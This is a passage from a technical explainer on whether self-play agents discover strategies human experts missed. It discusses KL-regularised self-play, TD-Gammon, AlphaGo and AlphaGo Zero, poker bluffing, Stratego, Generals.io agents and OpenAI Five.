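Here η sets the size of the change. The formula is the same as the one for KL(policy ‖ prior), except that the current policy replaces the human prior and η replaces 1/λ. Starting from human play with η = 20, which matches λ = 0.05, the agent uses the surprise tactic in 5 per cent of games after one update, 75 per cent after two and 99 per cent after three. With a fixed human prior, the rate would stay at 5 per cent.

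A human starting point by itself therefore only delays the agent in adopting a rare tactic that works, as long as the agent tries the tactic often enough to learn its value. These updates would never raise the probability of a tactic that starts at exactly zero.

### Which equilibrium does self-play reach?

The penalty's reference policy can have a lasting effect when several strategies are equally good. One example is Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker played with only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card, and the players can then bet one more chip. At equilibrium, the first player can bluff with the jack, the lowest card, at any rate from zero to one third, as long as the rest of the strategy is adjusted to match. Each of these equilibrium strategies loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand against a perfect opponent, so the result against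 such an opponent gives the player no reason to choose one bluffing rate over another.

In training with a KL penalty, the reference policy determines which of several equally good strategies the agent learns. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested this on Kuhn poker and five other games small enough to solve exactly. The agents learned by self-play with a KL(policy ‖ reference) penalty. In the main version, training reset the reference towards the agent's current policy at regular intervals. DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego, learned with a method of this type. Such methods are usually used to stop self-play from cycling through strategies.

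When the reference gave every action the same probability, the Kuhn poker agent bluffed with 18 per cent of its jacks. When the reference was an equilibrium with a bluffing rate of 10 per cent, the agent's rate was 10.7 per cent. Across Kuhn poker and four of the other games, the agents' strategies differed from the one Leal had requested by an average of only 0.007 in probability. They generally reached an equilibrium close to the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference.

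Even with the most frequent resets, how often the trained agent bluffed still depended on the reference. The agent bluffed about 7 per cent of the time when the reference bluffed 3 per cent of the time, and about 32 per cent when the reference bluffed 30 per cent.

Leal also separated the effect of the reference from that of the agent's starting policy, which made no visible difference. An agent that started with a bluffing rate of 5 per cent and had a reference at 30 per cent ended at 30 per cent. When Leal swapped the two numbers, the agent ended at 5 per cent.

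In AlphaStar's ablation, by contrast, human starting weights made the largest difference. The two results are compatible because Leal's games are small enough for the training program to calculate the value of every action exactly, so the agents did not need to find anything by chance. In StarCraft, an agent learns only about what it tries, and its starting weights strongly affect what it tries.

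Human players also generally don't play an equilibrium. Leal tested reference policies that were not equilibria and kept them fixed throughout training. The resulting policies had an exploitability of 0.08 to 0.25, counting the possible gains against both players. When the reference policies were equilibria and training reset them, the median was about 0.00005. Lowering the penalty's weight reduced exploitability at first, but training became unstable when the weight was too low. AlphaStar's penalty used a fixed policy learned from people, so it may also have preserved some human weaknesses.

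Leal found that the choice of equilibrium affected results only against imperfect opponents. Against a perfect opponent, the Kuhn agent's average result varied by only about 0.0001 chips across nine bluffing rates. Against a fixed opponent that folded too often, the agent did better the more it bluffed. Similarly, if StarCraft has equilibria with different amounts of cheese, agents trained with and without human data could be equally hard to exploit but use cheese at different rates. Their results could then differ against human players, who are all imperfect. The choice of equilibrium matters more in cooperative games, where two partners can fail because each follows a different good equilibrium.

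How far these findings extend to larger games is uncertain. Leal's games have only 2 to 12 decision situations, and the results in these games were sensitive to the size of the training updates. When the updates were too large, agents in one game appeared to have finished training and were close to equilibrium, but repeated runs with the same reference reached different equilibria. A difference between one StarCraft agent trained with human data and one trained without it could therefore also be due to chance, and researchers would need to repeat each training run several times to find out.

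## What did self-play find in board and card games that experts had missed?

Agents that start from random play have reached expert strength in several board games, while a version of AlphaStar trained without human data remained weaker than the easiest StarCraft II bot. Board games therefore let us study how a strong agent plays when it has never seen a human game. In backgammon and Go, researchers also trained similar programs on human games.

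### Backgammon

Backgammon players roll dice to move their checkers around a board in opposite directions, and the first to take all their checkers off wins. If an opponent lands on a lone checker, that checker goes back to the far end of the board. Two checkers on the same point are safe from this.

Gerald Tesauro of IBM built one program that learned from people and one that learned from itself. Neurogammon learned from recorded expert games, and it won the backgammon championship at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. TD-Gammon started from random weights and played against itself. Its network estimated the expected result of a position, and on each turn it chose the move that led to the best estimate. After each move, as Tesauro (1995) explains in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, training changed the network's weights by

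α · (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) · Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ · ∇Yₖ,

where Yₜ is the estimate at move t, α sets the size of the change, and the sum runs over all positions k up to t. The term ∇Yₖ is the direction in which the weights must move to raise the estimate for position k. If the estimated chance of winning rises from 50 to 60 per cent after a move, the earlier estimates were probably too low, so training raises them. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of the next estimate.

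The first self-play networks received only the number of checkers on each point. After 200,000 games, the best of them played about as well as Neurogammon, which had learned from experts and also received hand-made inputs that encoded expert concepts. Typical examples of such concepts in backgammon are the strength of a blockade and the chance of being hit. When Tesauro gave the same inputs to self-play networks, they became much stronger than Neurogammon.

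TD-Gammon used no human games, but its hand-made inputs reflected human ideas about what matters in a position. Every numbered version had these inputs, including the versions that changed experts' minds. A network without them might have evaluated the same moves differently.

In 1991, TD-Gammon 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three of the world's best players. After much more training, and with a short look-ahead search, version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

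TD-Gammon changed how people play the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. For about thirty years, nearly all experts had used the 1 to "slot", moving a single checker from their 6 point to their 5 point. The checker is likely to be hit there, but if it survives, the player can quickly build a strong position. TD-Gammon preferred to "split" the two checkers at the far end of the board by moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point. Robertie published its analysis in a backgammon magazine in 1992. A few top players tried the split and had some notable tournament successes, and others followed. By 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournaments.

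The split was a novel strong strategy in the sense used here because experts had misjudged it, although any of them could have seen the move. Its strength didn't depend on surprise, since it remained the standard choice after everyone knew about it. If anything, the play that humans habitually chose was riskier.

The published analysis was a "rollout", in which a computer plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice rolls and compares the average results. TD-Gammon played both sides in these games, so an error in its play could have biased the comparison. Tournament results avoid that problem, although the first players to adopt the split may also have been improving in other ways.

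The only evidence for another of TD-Gammon's suggestions comes from rollouts. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4. He hit an enemy checker and used the rest of the roll to build a block, and three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon recommended the same hit, but with the rest of the roll used to advance two checkers at the back. Its rollout put the gain at nearly a tenth of a point. Most experts accepted this result because by then they trusted TD-Gammon's rollouts more than any other method.

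The program also missed some plays that people could find. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top players, thought its judgement in complex positions was far better than his own, but he found it less than perfect in technical positions near the end of the game, where a person can often calculate the better play.

Tesauro thought that the dice in backgammon helped self-play to succeed. Even random players eventually finish a game, because of the dice and because pieces move backwards only when hit, so an untrained network gets results to learn from. AlphaStar's untrained agents had no such guarantee. The dice also push the program into positions it would not have chosen. In a game without dice, Tesauro warned, a program might see only a narrow range of positions and settle on a "horrible strategy" that works when it plays itself. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go.

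### Go with and without human games

Go has no dice, so AlphaGo Zero's developers added randomness to its training games. For the first 30 moves of each game, the program chose its moves at random, favouring those its search had examined most. It also mixed noise into its network's suggestions so that it might try any legal move.

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search then uses the network to explore possible continuations, and its choices are usually much better than the network's own. Training teaches the network to predict the choices of the search and the winner of the game. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues give the training cost for each position as

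cost = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a),

plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large. Here z is the actual result, v is the predicted result, π(a) is the share of the search devoted to move a, and p(a) is the network's probability for that move. The second term has the same form as the cost in imitation learning. AlphaGo Zero imitates its own search where other programs imitate people.

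To measure the effect of self-play, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on games from KGS, an online Go server. The human-trained network played better at first, but the self-play network was beating it within 24 hours of training. They also tested both kinds of network on a collection of professional games.

| Network | Chose the professional's move | Error in predicting the winner |
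|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

A network that gave both players an equal chance in every game would have an error of 0.25. According to the paper's text, the human-trained network predicted the winner better, but these figures show the opposite.

AlphaGo Zero predicted professionals' moves less accurately than a network trained to copy people, which Silver and colleagues took as a sign that it may have learned a "qualitatively different" strategy. But without seeing a human game, it still chose the professional's move about half the time, almost as often as the other network. The stronger self-play network also agreed with professionals more often than the weaker one did, although it was larger as well as better trained. Strong players often disagree, so these figures would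 be easier to interpret if we knew how often one professional picks another's move. On this evidence, self-play mostly found moves that professionals also choose, and any real novelty must lie in a minority of positions.

The comparison is between self-play and imitation alone, so it does not show whether starting from human games and then training by self-play would have led to a different style. AlphaGo Master is a closer test. It used the same network design and training method as AlphaGo Zero but started by imitating people, and it lost to AlphaGo Zero 11–89. However, it also had hand-made inputs and an older way of evaluating positions, so we can't attribute the loss to human games alone.

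AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 victory over the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol is even harder to interpret, because much of the margin came from changes in network design that had nothing to do with human data. When Silver and colleagues trained old and new network designs on the same games, a new type of layer improved the rating by over 600 points, and merging two networks into one improved it by about 600 more.

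### Corner sequences and ladders

Silver and colleagues also recorded when AlphaGo Zero first played five human joseki (standard corner sequences), and which corner sequences it played most often as training went on. After ten hours, it most often played a weak corner move. After 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, a sequence common among professionals in which a player enters the opponent's corner at the point on the third line from each edge. It later switched to a previously unknown variation of that sequence.

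The variation was probably strong and did not rely on surprise, because AlphaGo Zero came to prefer it against copies of itself that had also learned it and could search for a reply. Training could not reveal a weakness that both copies shared, however, and people have since found attacks that beat strong Go programs. Silver has said that top professionals took up some of the new sequences, which is the best outside evidence that those sequences are strong.

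*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, says that this progress through the joseki reminds Go players of discovering the same sequences themselves. The program also played like a human beginner after three hours, concentrating greedily on capturing stones, and after 19 hours it had learned the basics of keeping groups of stones alive.

Yet AlphaGo Zero learned about ladders surprisingly late, although they are among the first things people learn. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it with each move. The chase succeeds unless the group reaches a friendly stone, which may be on the far side of the board. Silver and colleagues don't explain the delay, but a likely reason is that a ladder pays off only after a long series of correct moves, like the StarCraft plans discussed earlier. A teacher can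 explain the pattern quickly, and the training data for a network that imitates people includes examples of players acting on it from the start.

Mok Jin-seok, who directed the South Korean national Go team, said after watching a few of AlphaGo Zero's games that it seemed to play more like a human than the earlier versions, which had first trained on human games.

### Move 37

The most famous unusual move by a Go program came from a version of AlphaGo first trained on human games, so that training evidently did not confine it to human moves. AlphaGo played the move in March 2016, in the second game of its 4–1 win over Lee Sedol. On move 37, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would rarely play so early, and commentators at first wondered whether it was a mistake. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo had estimated the chance that a person would play there at about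 one in ten thousand.

AlphaGo used human data mainly to choose which moves to search. Its policy network learned to predict expert moves and then improved through reinforcement learning. Its value network, which estimated who was winning, learned from the results of games that AlphaGo played against itself. In the match, AlphaGo's search used both networks. AlphaGo's first technical account, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), reports that the search worked better with suggestions from the policy trained only on human moves than from the one improved by reinforcement learning, presumably because people consider a wider variety of good moves.

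The search simulates many continuations. At each step it follows the move with the highest total of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average result found so far after move a, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P(a) is the policy network's probability for the move, n(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the total for all moves. The constant c sets how much the search explores. At first the search mostly follows the policy network. As simulations accumulate, the second term shrinks for moves the search has tried often, so Q(a) matters more.

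Suppose a position looks even, and one favourite move has a probability of one half and has received every simulation so far. If untried moves also count as even, as they do in AlphaGo Zero, a move with a probability of one in ten gets its first simulation after about four others, while a move with a probability of one in ten thousand gets its first after about 5,000. If that move's results are good, the search keeps returning to it, and its low probability soon stops mattering.

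A search can still end before it tries an unlikely move. If the favourite appears to have a 52.5 per cent chance of winning and c is 1, the search doesn't try the rare move until it has run about 260,000 simulations. Human data can therefore cause a search to miss a good move if the search is too short. More search can overcome this, whereas a KL penalty with a fixed weight keeps counting against the move however strong the evidence for it.

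AlphaGo thus needed both a search long enough to reach move 37 and a value network that rated the resulting position highly. The value network was trained on self-play games, so self-play probably contributed to the discovery even though AlphaGo's training had started with human games. We can't tell how much it contributed without rerunning the position with parts of AlphaGo removed or replaced, for example with a value network trained only on human games.

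AlphaGo's win is only weak evidence about the quality of move 37, because it was one move among many. Comparing it with its alternatives using strong programs trained without human games would be a better check. Surprise is also less useful in Go than in StarCraft, because both players see the whole board, and Lee had time to think about his reply. Go has trick plays, which gain if the opponent answers wrongly and lose if not, but a search that looks for the opponent's best answers should reject them.

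### Learning Go without search

AlphaGo Zero's network learned from search at every move, so its new corner sequences may come as much from search as from self-play. The Go program QZero uses no search, either in training or in play. It learns the value of each possible move from stored games against itself. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained it for five months on seven graphics processors without human data.

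QZero had trouble starting to learn from scratch because it normally corrects each estimate using its estimate for the next position, which is useless while both are random. In three attempts to start this way, the network ended up giving everything the same value. When Liu and Wang instead began by training it on the final results of games, all three new attempts succeeded.

On an online Go platform, QZero settled at 5 dan, a strong amateur rank, with an estimated Elo of 2,000 to 2,100. Liu and Wang call this comparable to AlphaGo's network without search, which was rated about 2,200. AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, and top professionals are rated around 3,600 to 3,800.

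QZero learned standard ideas such as territory, influence and how to keep groups alive, so self-play can find a good deal of human Go knowledge without search. But QZero is too weak a player to show whether self-play alone would find joseki that professionals had missed. Liu and Wang also did not train a version on human games for comparison.

The designers' preferences entered QZero through its reward. Go programs that care only about winning often give away points late in the game once the result is safe, which looks odd to people but costs the program nothing. To encourage QZero to keep competing, Liu and Wang used

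reward = ± (5 + 2 · log₁₀(1 + margin)),

with a plus sign for a win and a minus sign for a loss. A win by half a point earns about 5.4, and a win by 50.5 points earns about 8.4. Imagine a choice between a certain win by half a point and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of winning by 50.5 points and a 20 per cent chance of losing by half a point. The gamble has an average reward of about 5.7, so QZero should take it, while a program rewarded only for winning should not. An unusual move by QZero could therefore come from this rule rather than from a discovery about Go.

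### Bluffing in poker

In games with hidden information, even a perfect player has to be unpredictable, so strong strategies are harder to tell apart from surprise tactics. Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in January 2017. It often bet more than the pot (the money already at stake), sometimes several times as much. Professionals seldom made these "overbets".

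Libratus learned without records of human play, but it calculated its basic strategy by regret minimisation on a simplified version of the game, rather than learning a policy like AlphaGo's. The program repeatedly plays the game against itself. For each action at each decision, it adds up how much more it would have won by always taking that action than by following its current strategy. This total is the action's regret. The program's next strategy chooses actions in proportion to their regret, ignoring any with negative regret. If betting has a regret of 30, checking 10 and folding −5, it bets three quarters of the time and checks one quarter. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all these strategies approaches a Nash equilibrium.

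A simplified end to a hand shows why an equilibrium might include overbets. Suppose one player has a certain winner 40 per cent of the time and a worthless hand otherwise. The opponent can beat only the worthless hand and does not know which one the player has. If the pot is P and the bet is B, the opponent is indifferent between calling and folding when bluffs make up B / (P + 2B) of the bets. The player then earns an average of P from each hand it bets.

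If the player bets the size of the pot, a third of the bets should be bluffs. The player bets with the 40 per cent of hands that win and bluffs with another 20 per cent, gaining 0.6 pots on average. If the bet is three times the pot, three sevenths of the bets should be bluffs. The player then bluffs with 30 per cent of hands and gains 0.7 pots on average. In this example, the overbet earns more even though the opponent knows exactly how often the player bluffs.

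Real hands are more complicated, so the match results matter. The professionals played 120,000 hands over 20 days and met in the evenings to look for weaknesses. According to *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* by Brown and Sandholm (2018), Libratus won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). If Libratus had relied on its bets being unfamiliar, it should have lost its advantage as the professionals studied them. But between sessions Libratus also calculated better responses to bet sizes its opponents had used, so human play did influence it during the match. We also can't tell from the overall result how much the overbets contributed, and no one trained a version of Libratus on human hands for comparison.

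### Stratego

Stratego hides far more information than poker does. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, which are revealed only in battle, and tries to capture the opponent's flag. DeepNash learned the game from scratch, and DeepMind (2022) described its play as very hard to exploit. It reached the all-time top three on Gravon, a large Stratego website, but the best human players remained stronger.

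Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe a stronger agent, Ataraxos, in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. They first presented it in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. Ataraxos trained on 163 million games against itself, which cost a few thousand dollars. One network arranges its pieces, another chooses moves, and a third predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from the game so far. A short search then improves each move.

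Training pulled the move network towards random play and weakened the pull over time. When Sokota and colleagues weakened it too quickly, the agent improved fast at first, but its choices became predictable. It then stopped learning, and opponents could often exploit it easily. The pull towards random play kept the agent trying different plans, as the KL penalty did for AlphaStar, but without favouring human ones.

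The main test of Ataraxos was well suited to showing whether it relied on surprise tactics. Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, played it 20 times over three weeks. He knew that it would not adapt to him, had time to prepare between games, and earned money for each win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. If its strength had come from surprise tactics, Niemeijer should have found answers to them. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors at the 2025 world championship, but those games are weaker evidence that it didn't rely on surprise, because visitors had little chance to study its play.

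The match shows that Ataraxos plays very well, but it could be carrying out familiar plans better than people do. To find out whether it uses plans that experts had missed, researchers would need to compare its piece arrangements and bluffs with those in human games. Repeating the comparison with an agent trained on human replays would show whether the replays made a difference.

### What people learned from the programs

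If machine strategies are sound, people who study them should improve. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to compare the estimated chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. Professionals made better moves by this measure after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that were new to the recorded games, and these novel moves became associated with higher quality.

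This suggests that the new moves were more than surprise tactics. A strong Go program scored them on the assumption that the opponent would reply competently, so a trick that works only against an unprepared person should score poorly. But players who copied such programs would have scored well even where the programs were wrong. Professionals also changed how they trained in these years, so comparing periods can't separate the effect of new ideas from the effect of practising with a much stronger partner.

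Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested the transfer of ideas directly in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They studied DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). They looked for patterns in its network's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play its search preferred from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if another network could learn it from examples and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

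Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and tried new positions based on the same patterns. All four did better the second time. Experts can apparently learn some of AlphaZero's patterns, which would be difficult if its unusual moves were arbitrary. But there were only four players, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. The correct answers were AlphaZero's own moves, so the test measured how well the grandmasters learned to predict AlphaZero, not whether they won more games.

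## Can agents learn real-time games without replays, and how do they then play?

In a real-time game, both sides act at once and a match can run to thousands of steps. Agents for Generals.io, Dota 2 and Quake III have still learned such games by self-play from random weights, although AlphaStar failed without human data. Generals.io is the most useful case because one group built a strong agent with human replays and a stronger one without them.

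### How Generals.io works

Each player starts on a grid with one cell, called the general, and wins by capturing the opponent's general. On every half-second turn, a player can move half the units on a cell, or all but one of them, to a neighbouring cell. When two armies meet, they cancel one for one, and the larger army takes the cell with its remaining units. A general produces one unit every other turn. So does a castle, but capturing a neutral castle takes 40 to 50 units. Every 50 turns, each cell a player owns also gains a unit.

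Players see only their own cells and adjacent ones. A scoreboard shows each side's total land and army, so a player can tell that an opponent has stopped expanding and is saving up units, but not where those units are. As in StarCraft, players must choose between building an economy and attacking early.

### The agent that started from human games

Straka and Schmid downloaded 347,000 replays for their 2025 agent and kept 16,320, each with at least one highly rated player. In many of the others, both players sat idle. According to Straka's 2026 account of both projects, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, a network whose training data included those idle games learned to do nothing. After three hours of imitation learning on one graphics processor (GPU), the agent was good enough for roughly the top 150 on the public ranking, but Straka and Schmid still found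 its play narrow and easy to exploit.

They then trained it by self-play for 36 hours. Both Generals.io agents learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. In the 2026 agent's settings, PPO maximizes the average of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A).

Here A is the advantage, which measures how much better a move turned out than the agent expected. The ratio ρ is the move's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps that ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. Raising a good move's probability by more than 20 per cent in one update therefore doesn't improve the training objective any further. Since PPO limits change only relative to the agent's latest policy, human habits can fade over many updates.

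The 2025 agent probably kept more of them than this suggests. To save time, Straka froze most of the network during self-play and trained only the final parts, which choose moves and estimate who is winning. The frozen layers, which process the board, had been trained only on human games.

Self-play with a reward only for winning made the agent extremely aggressive. It mostly gathered its army and attacked, and it never invested in a castle. This strategy took it into the top 100, but players who defended well could beat it. As with TStarBot-X, starting from weights trained on human play did not prevent the agent from settling on a rush.

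Straka and Schmid responded by adding a reward for gaining an advantage in land, army and castles. After each move, the agent received an extra

φ(new situation) − φ(old situation),

where φ = 0.3 · land + 0.3 · army + 0.4 · castles. Each term is the logarithm of the agent's total divided by the opponent's, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. If φ is zero once the game is over, these extra rewards add up to −φ(starting situation), however the agent plays. The best strategies are therefore the same with or without the extra reward.

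In practice, training stops before it reaches the best strategy, and the extra reward affects which strategy the agent ends up with. Straka found that different weights on land, army and castles produced visibly different players. One expanded more, another hoarded units and a third favoured castles. Two agents can therefore play quite differently for reasons unrelated to replays.

Finally, the agent trained against a pool of three earlier versions. It reached the top 25 and won 54.8 per cent of 529 games against Human.exe, a hand-written program that had been the strongest bot. It won only about one game in ten against the top five players.

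Some of the agent's improvement appeared only against earlier versions of itself. In 2,000 games per pairing, the first self-play agent beat the imitation agent in 68.8 per cent of games, the agent with the extra reward beat that self-play agent in 71.9 per cent, and the version trained against the pool beat its predecessor in 70.2 per cent. If skill carried over fully between opponents, as it does in the Elo model, the last two agents should have beaten the imitation agent in about 85 and 93 per cent of games, but both won 73.6 per cent. The changes did help against real players, who were a better test than the imitation agent. Straka thinks this was mostly because of the extra reward.

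### Feints, backdoors and dead ends

Straka and Schmid describe several habits of the 2025 agent. When two armies approached each other, it sidestepped and feinted with movements "not seen even by the top players". It was good at turning a small lead into a large one, for example by capturing enemy land just before the turn on which all land produces units. It also made small, useful moves far from the fighting, which most players overlook because they don't watch the whole grid.

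The habit closest to a StarCraft proxy was "backdooring". The agent often created islands of its own cells inside enemy territory and launched surprise attacks from them. But the agent learned from human games, and Straka and Schmid don't say whether those games contained similar attacks. Sending an army around the opponent through the fog is known to be possible in Generals.io, so the agent may have copied the idea and improved on it. The feints are better evidence of something new, although the developers' description of them as "not seen" is a judgement, not a count from the replays.

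In a few games the agent also made mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. It moved into dead ends between mountains and could not find its way out. Straka and Schmid blame this on the agent's lack of look-ahead and on a type of network that is bad at estimating distances. At other times it pursued one aim and ignored everything else, in one case capturing castles while under attack.

### The agent that never saw a human game

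The 2026 agent began training with random weights and with the generals placed close together. Its developers moved the generals farther apart each time it could win at least 60 per cent of its games against an opponent making random moves. They also gave it a small reward for varying its choices, to stop it settling too soon on a narrow strategy. Results were no better when they instead trained it to stay close to several simple hand-designed policies.

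Straka and colleagues trained the agent for seven days on four GPUs. They rewrote the game to run on the GPU too, which made it thousands of times faster. Their settings imply about 40 billion turns of practice, or 80 billion decisions counting both sides. (Straka's account gives 260 billion steps, which doesn't match those settings.) The 2025 agent had learned from only about 143 million.

The new agent reached first place on a ranking of over 5,000 players. It led all ten weekly rankings during a two-month test and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games in that period. It beat Human.exe 13–0 and the 2025 agent 22–1, and a connection failure caused its one loss. It won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time.

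These repeated matches make it unlikely that the agent relied on cheese, because its weights stayed fixed and opponents who played it dozens of times could look for a counter. After the test period, it won 12 of 15 further games against Mithraaaa and shimatetsu, the two highest-rated human players. The sample is small, but it shows no sign that those players had found a reliable counter.

Much less is known about how this agent plays. Its self-play games average about 730 turns, so it doesn't appear to depend on an immediate rush. The creator of Human.exe called the agent's ability to "flow army in complex situations" phenomenal. Straka and colleagues did not report whether the agent feints, takes castles or uses backdoors more often than people or the 2025 agent do.

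They did find evidence that the agent had learned to work out where the enemy general was hidden. One part of the network gives more weight to some areas of the board. After the two sides had met but before the agent had seen the enemy general, the area with the most weight was on or next to the general's true location on 79 per cent of turns, compared with 12 per cent for random guessing. Straka and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the agent uses the information to choose its moves. Human players make the same kind of inference, but the agent had no human examples to learn it from.

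Discounting delayed rewards, a seemingly minor training choice, can also produce odd play. Many training methods multiply a reward by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.999, a win 500 turns away is worth 0.61 times as much as an immediate one. Straka explains that a discounted agent stalls when it is losing, to postpone the penalty, and takes unnecessary risks when it is winning, to collect the reward sooner. The 2026 agent used γ = 1 to avoid this. An observer might well attribute stalling caused by discounting to the absence of human examples.

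### What the two Generals.io agents show

The agents differ in much more than their use of replays.

| | 2025 agent | 2026 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Imitation of 16,320 human games | Random |
| Reward | Winning, plus land, army and castles | Winning only |
| Final training opponents | Three earlier versions | Current version |
| Network | Convolutional, mostly frozen during self-play | Transformer, fully trained |
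| Practice by self-play | About 143 million decisions | About 80 billion decisions |
| GPU time | 39 hours | 672 hours |

The 2026 agent also played with an average of its weights from roughly the last thousand updates. Near the end of training, the averaged weights were 32 Elo points stronger than the latest weights.

The 2026 agent beat the best Generals.io players without learning from human replays, so replays aren't necessary for reaching that level. This doesn't show that replays held the 2025 agent back, because the 2026 agent also had over 500 times as much practice. Nobody has reported training the 2026 network with the same reward and amount of practice but starting from weights learned from human replays. An agent trained that way might reach the same strength sooner, or it might keep human habits that make it weaker.

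The comparison does suggest that the 2025 agent was aggressive early because it had too little experience to discover slower strategies, which is Straka's explanation. That agent became stuck on attacking when it was rewarded only for winning, while the 2026 agent had the same basic reward and became the strongest player. Lack of experience is a plausible cause, since a rush works well against copies that have not yet learned to defend. The frozen layers are another possible cause, because features learned from human games may not have been enough for a different style of play.

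### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Small computer-controlled units called creeps march continually towards the enemy base along three paths, or lanes. Heroes collect gold and spend it on items that make them stronger.

In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI Five over ten months, starting from random weights. It played 80 per cent of its training games against its current version and the rest against older versions. The researchers limited the game to 17 of its 117 heroes and removed items that let one player control several units. Scripts bought items, chose which abilities to improve and controlled the courier that delivers purchases.

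Human games influenced the training in one small way. To prepare the agent for varied opponents, the developers randomly changed the scripted list of purchases, drawing new items according to how often people buy them for each hero. This affected the situations the agent met but did not show it how a person would act in them.

The rewards contained far more human guidance. A victory was worth 5 points and destroying an enemy barracks 6, while a hero lost 1 point for dying. Each unit of gold was worth 0.006 points, so 1,000 gold was worth more than a victory, before adjustments for game time and for sharing among teammates. The developers chose these values from their knowledge of the game and thought the rewards had probably influenced the agent's style of play.

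Early in training, OpenAI Five preferred large group fights to collecting resources, so it won quickly if it gained an early lead and lost slowly if it didn't. The developers' match records fit this pattern. In August 2018, it played eight games against strong teams. It won three, with its opponents surrendering within 25 minutes, and lost five, each lasting more than 35 minutes. By October, it could win games lasting 48 minutes.

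AlphaStar's agents also favoured rushes early in training and later dropped them, even though they had first learned from human replays. Aggression early in training therefore seems common in self-play with or without replays. Attacking may be easier to learn than holding off an attack while building up strength.

At one stage, OpenAI Five's five heroes stayed together in one lane and fought whoever came. Berner and colleagues considered this a dead end because the team gave up the resources in the other lanes, so they began assigning heroes to lanes at random and penalizing them for leaving. A later test suggested that this change made little difference to early progress. Still, the final agent's style partly reflects its developers' decision to discourage a strategy they thought was bad.

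The final agent played much like people in many respects. For instance, it learned to concentrate resources on its strongest heroes, as human teams do. Players noticed a few differences:

- It moved heroes between parts of the map much more often than people do.
- It attacked with badly wounded heroes when a person would usually retreat.
- It readily spent items, and abilities that take a long time to recharge, where people tend to save them for a better opportunity.

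These habits differ from human play in degree, unlike a proxy or a new opening. Better judgement about when a risk is worth taking could explain why OpenAI Five retreats less and spends more, but so could its reward. OpenAI Five discounted future rewards over a horizon that grew from one minute to 14 minutes, while a game lasts about 45. This discounting makes using an ability now relatively attractive. No one trained a version on human replays, so we can't tell whether imitation would have removed these habits.

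The agent also rated heroes differently from people in some cases. It rated Sniper highly, as human players do, but undervalued Earthshaker because it had trouble with the geometry of the hero's most distinctive ability, which creates a wall across the ground.

### The public matches

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, two games to none. Five days later the developers opened it to the public for four days, to see whether creative players could find a way to exploit it. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, or 99.4 per cent. Those wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, often because they were losing. Without those games, its record was 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0 per cent.

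The 42 losses were to 29 teams, so at least one team won more than once. Berner and colleagues do not describe how any of these teams won. A team that won repeatedly might have found a dependable exploit, or it might just have been very good and played many games. The high overall win rate shows that most teams did not find such an exploit in four days, but a few may have.

OpenAI Five's developers changed the game or the network more than twenty times during training, each time transferring the existing weights to the new version. They then trained another agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version. It used about a fifth of the computing power and won over 98 per cent of its games against OpenAI Five. Rerun also benefited from a simpler, better-informed training schedule, but the developers noted that the old agent had stopped improving at a lower level. Weights that save time at first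 may therefore limit an agent later, and weights learned from people might do the same.

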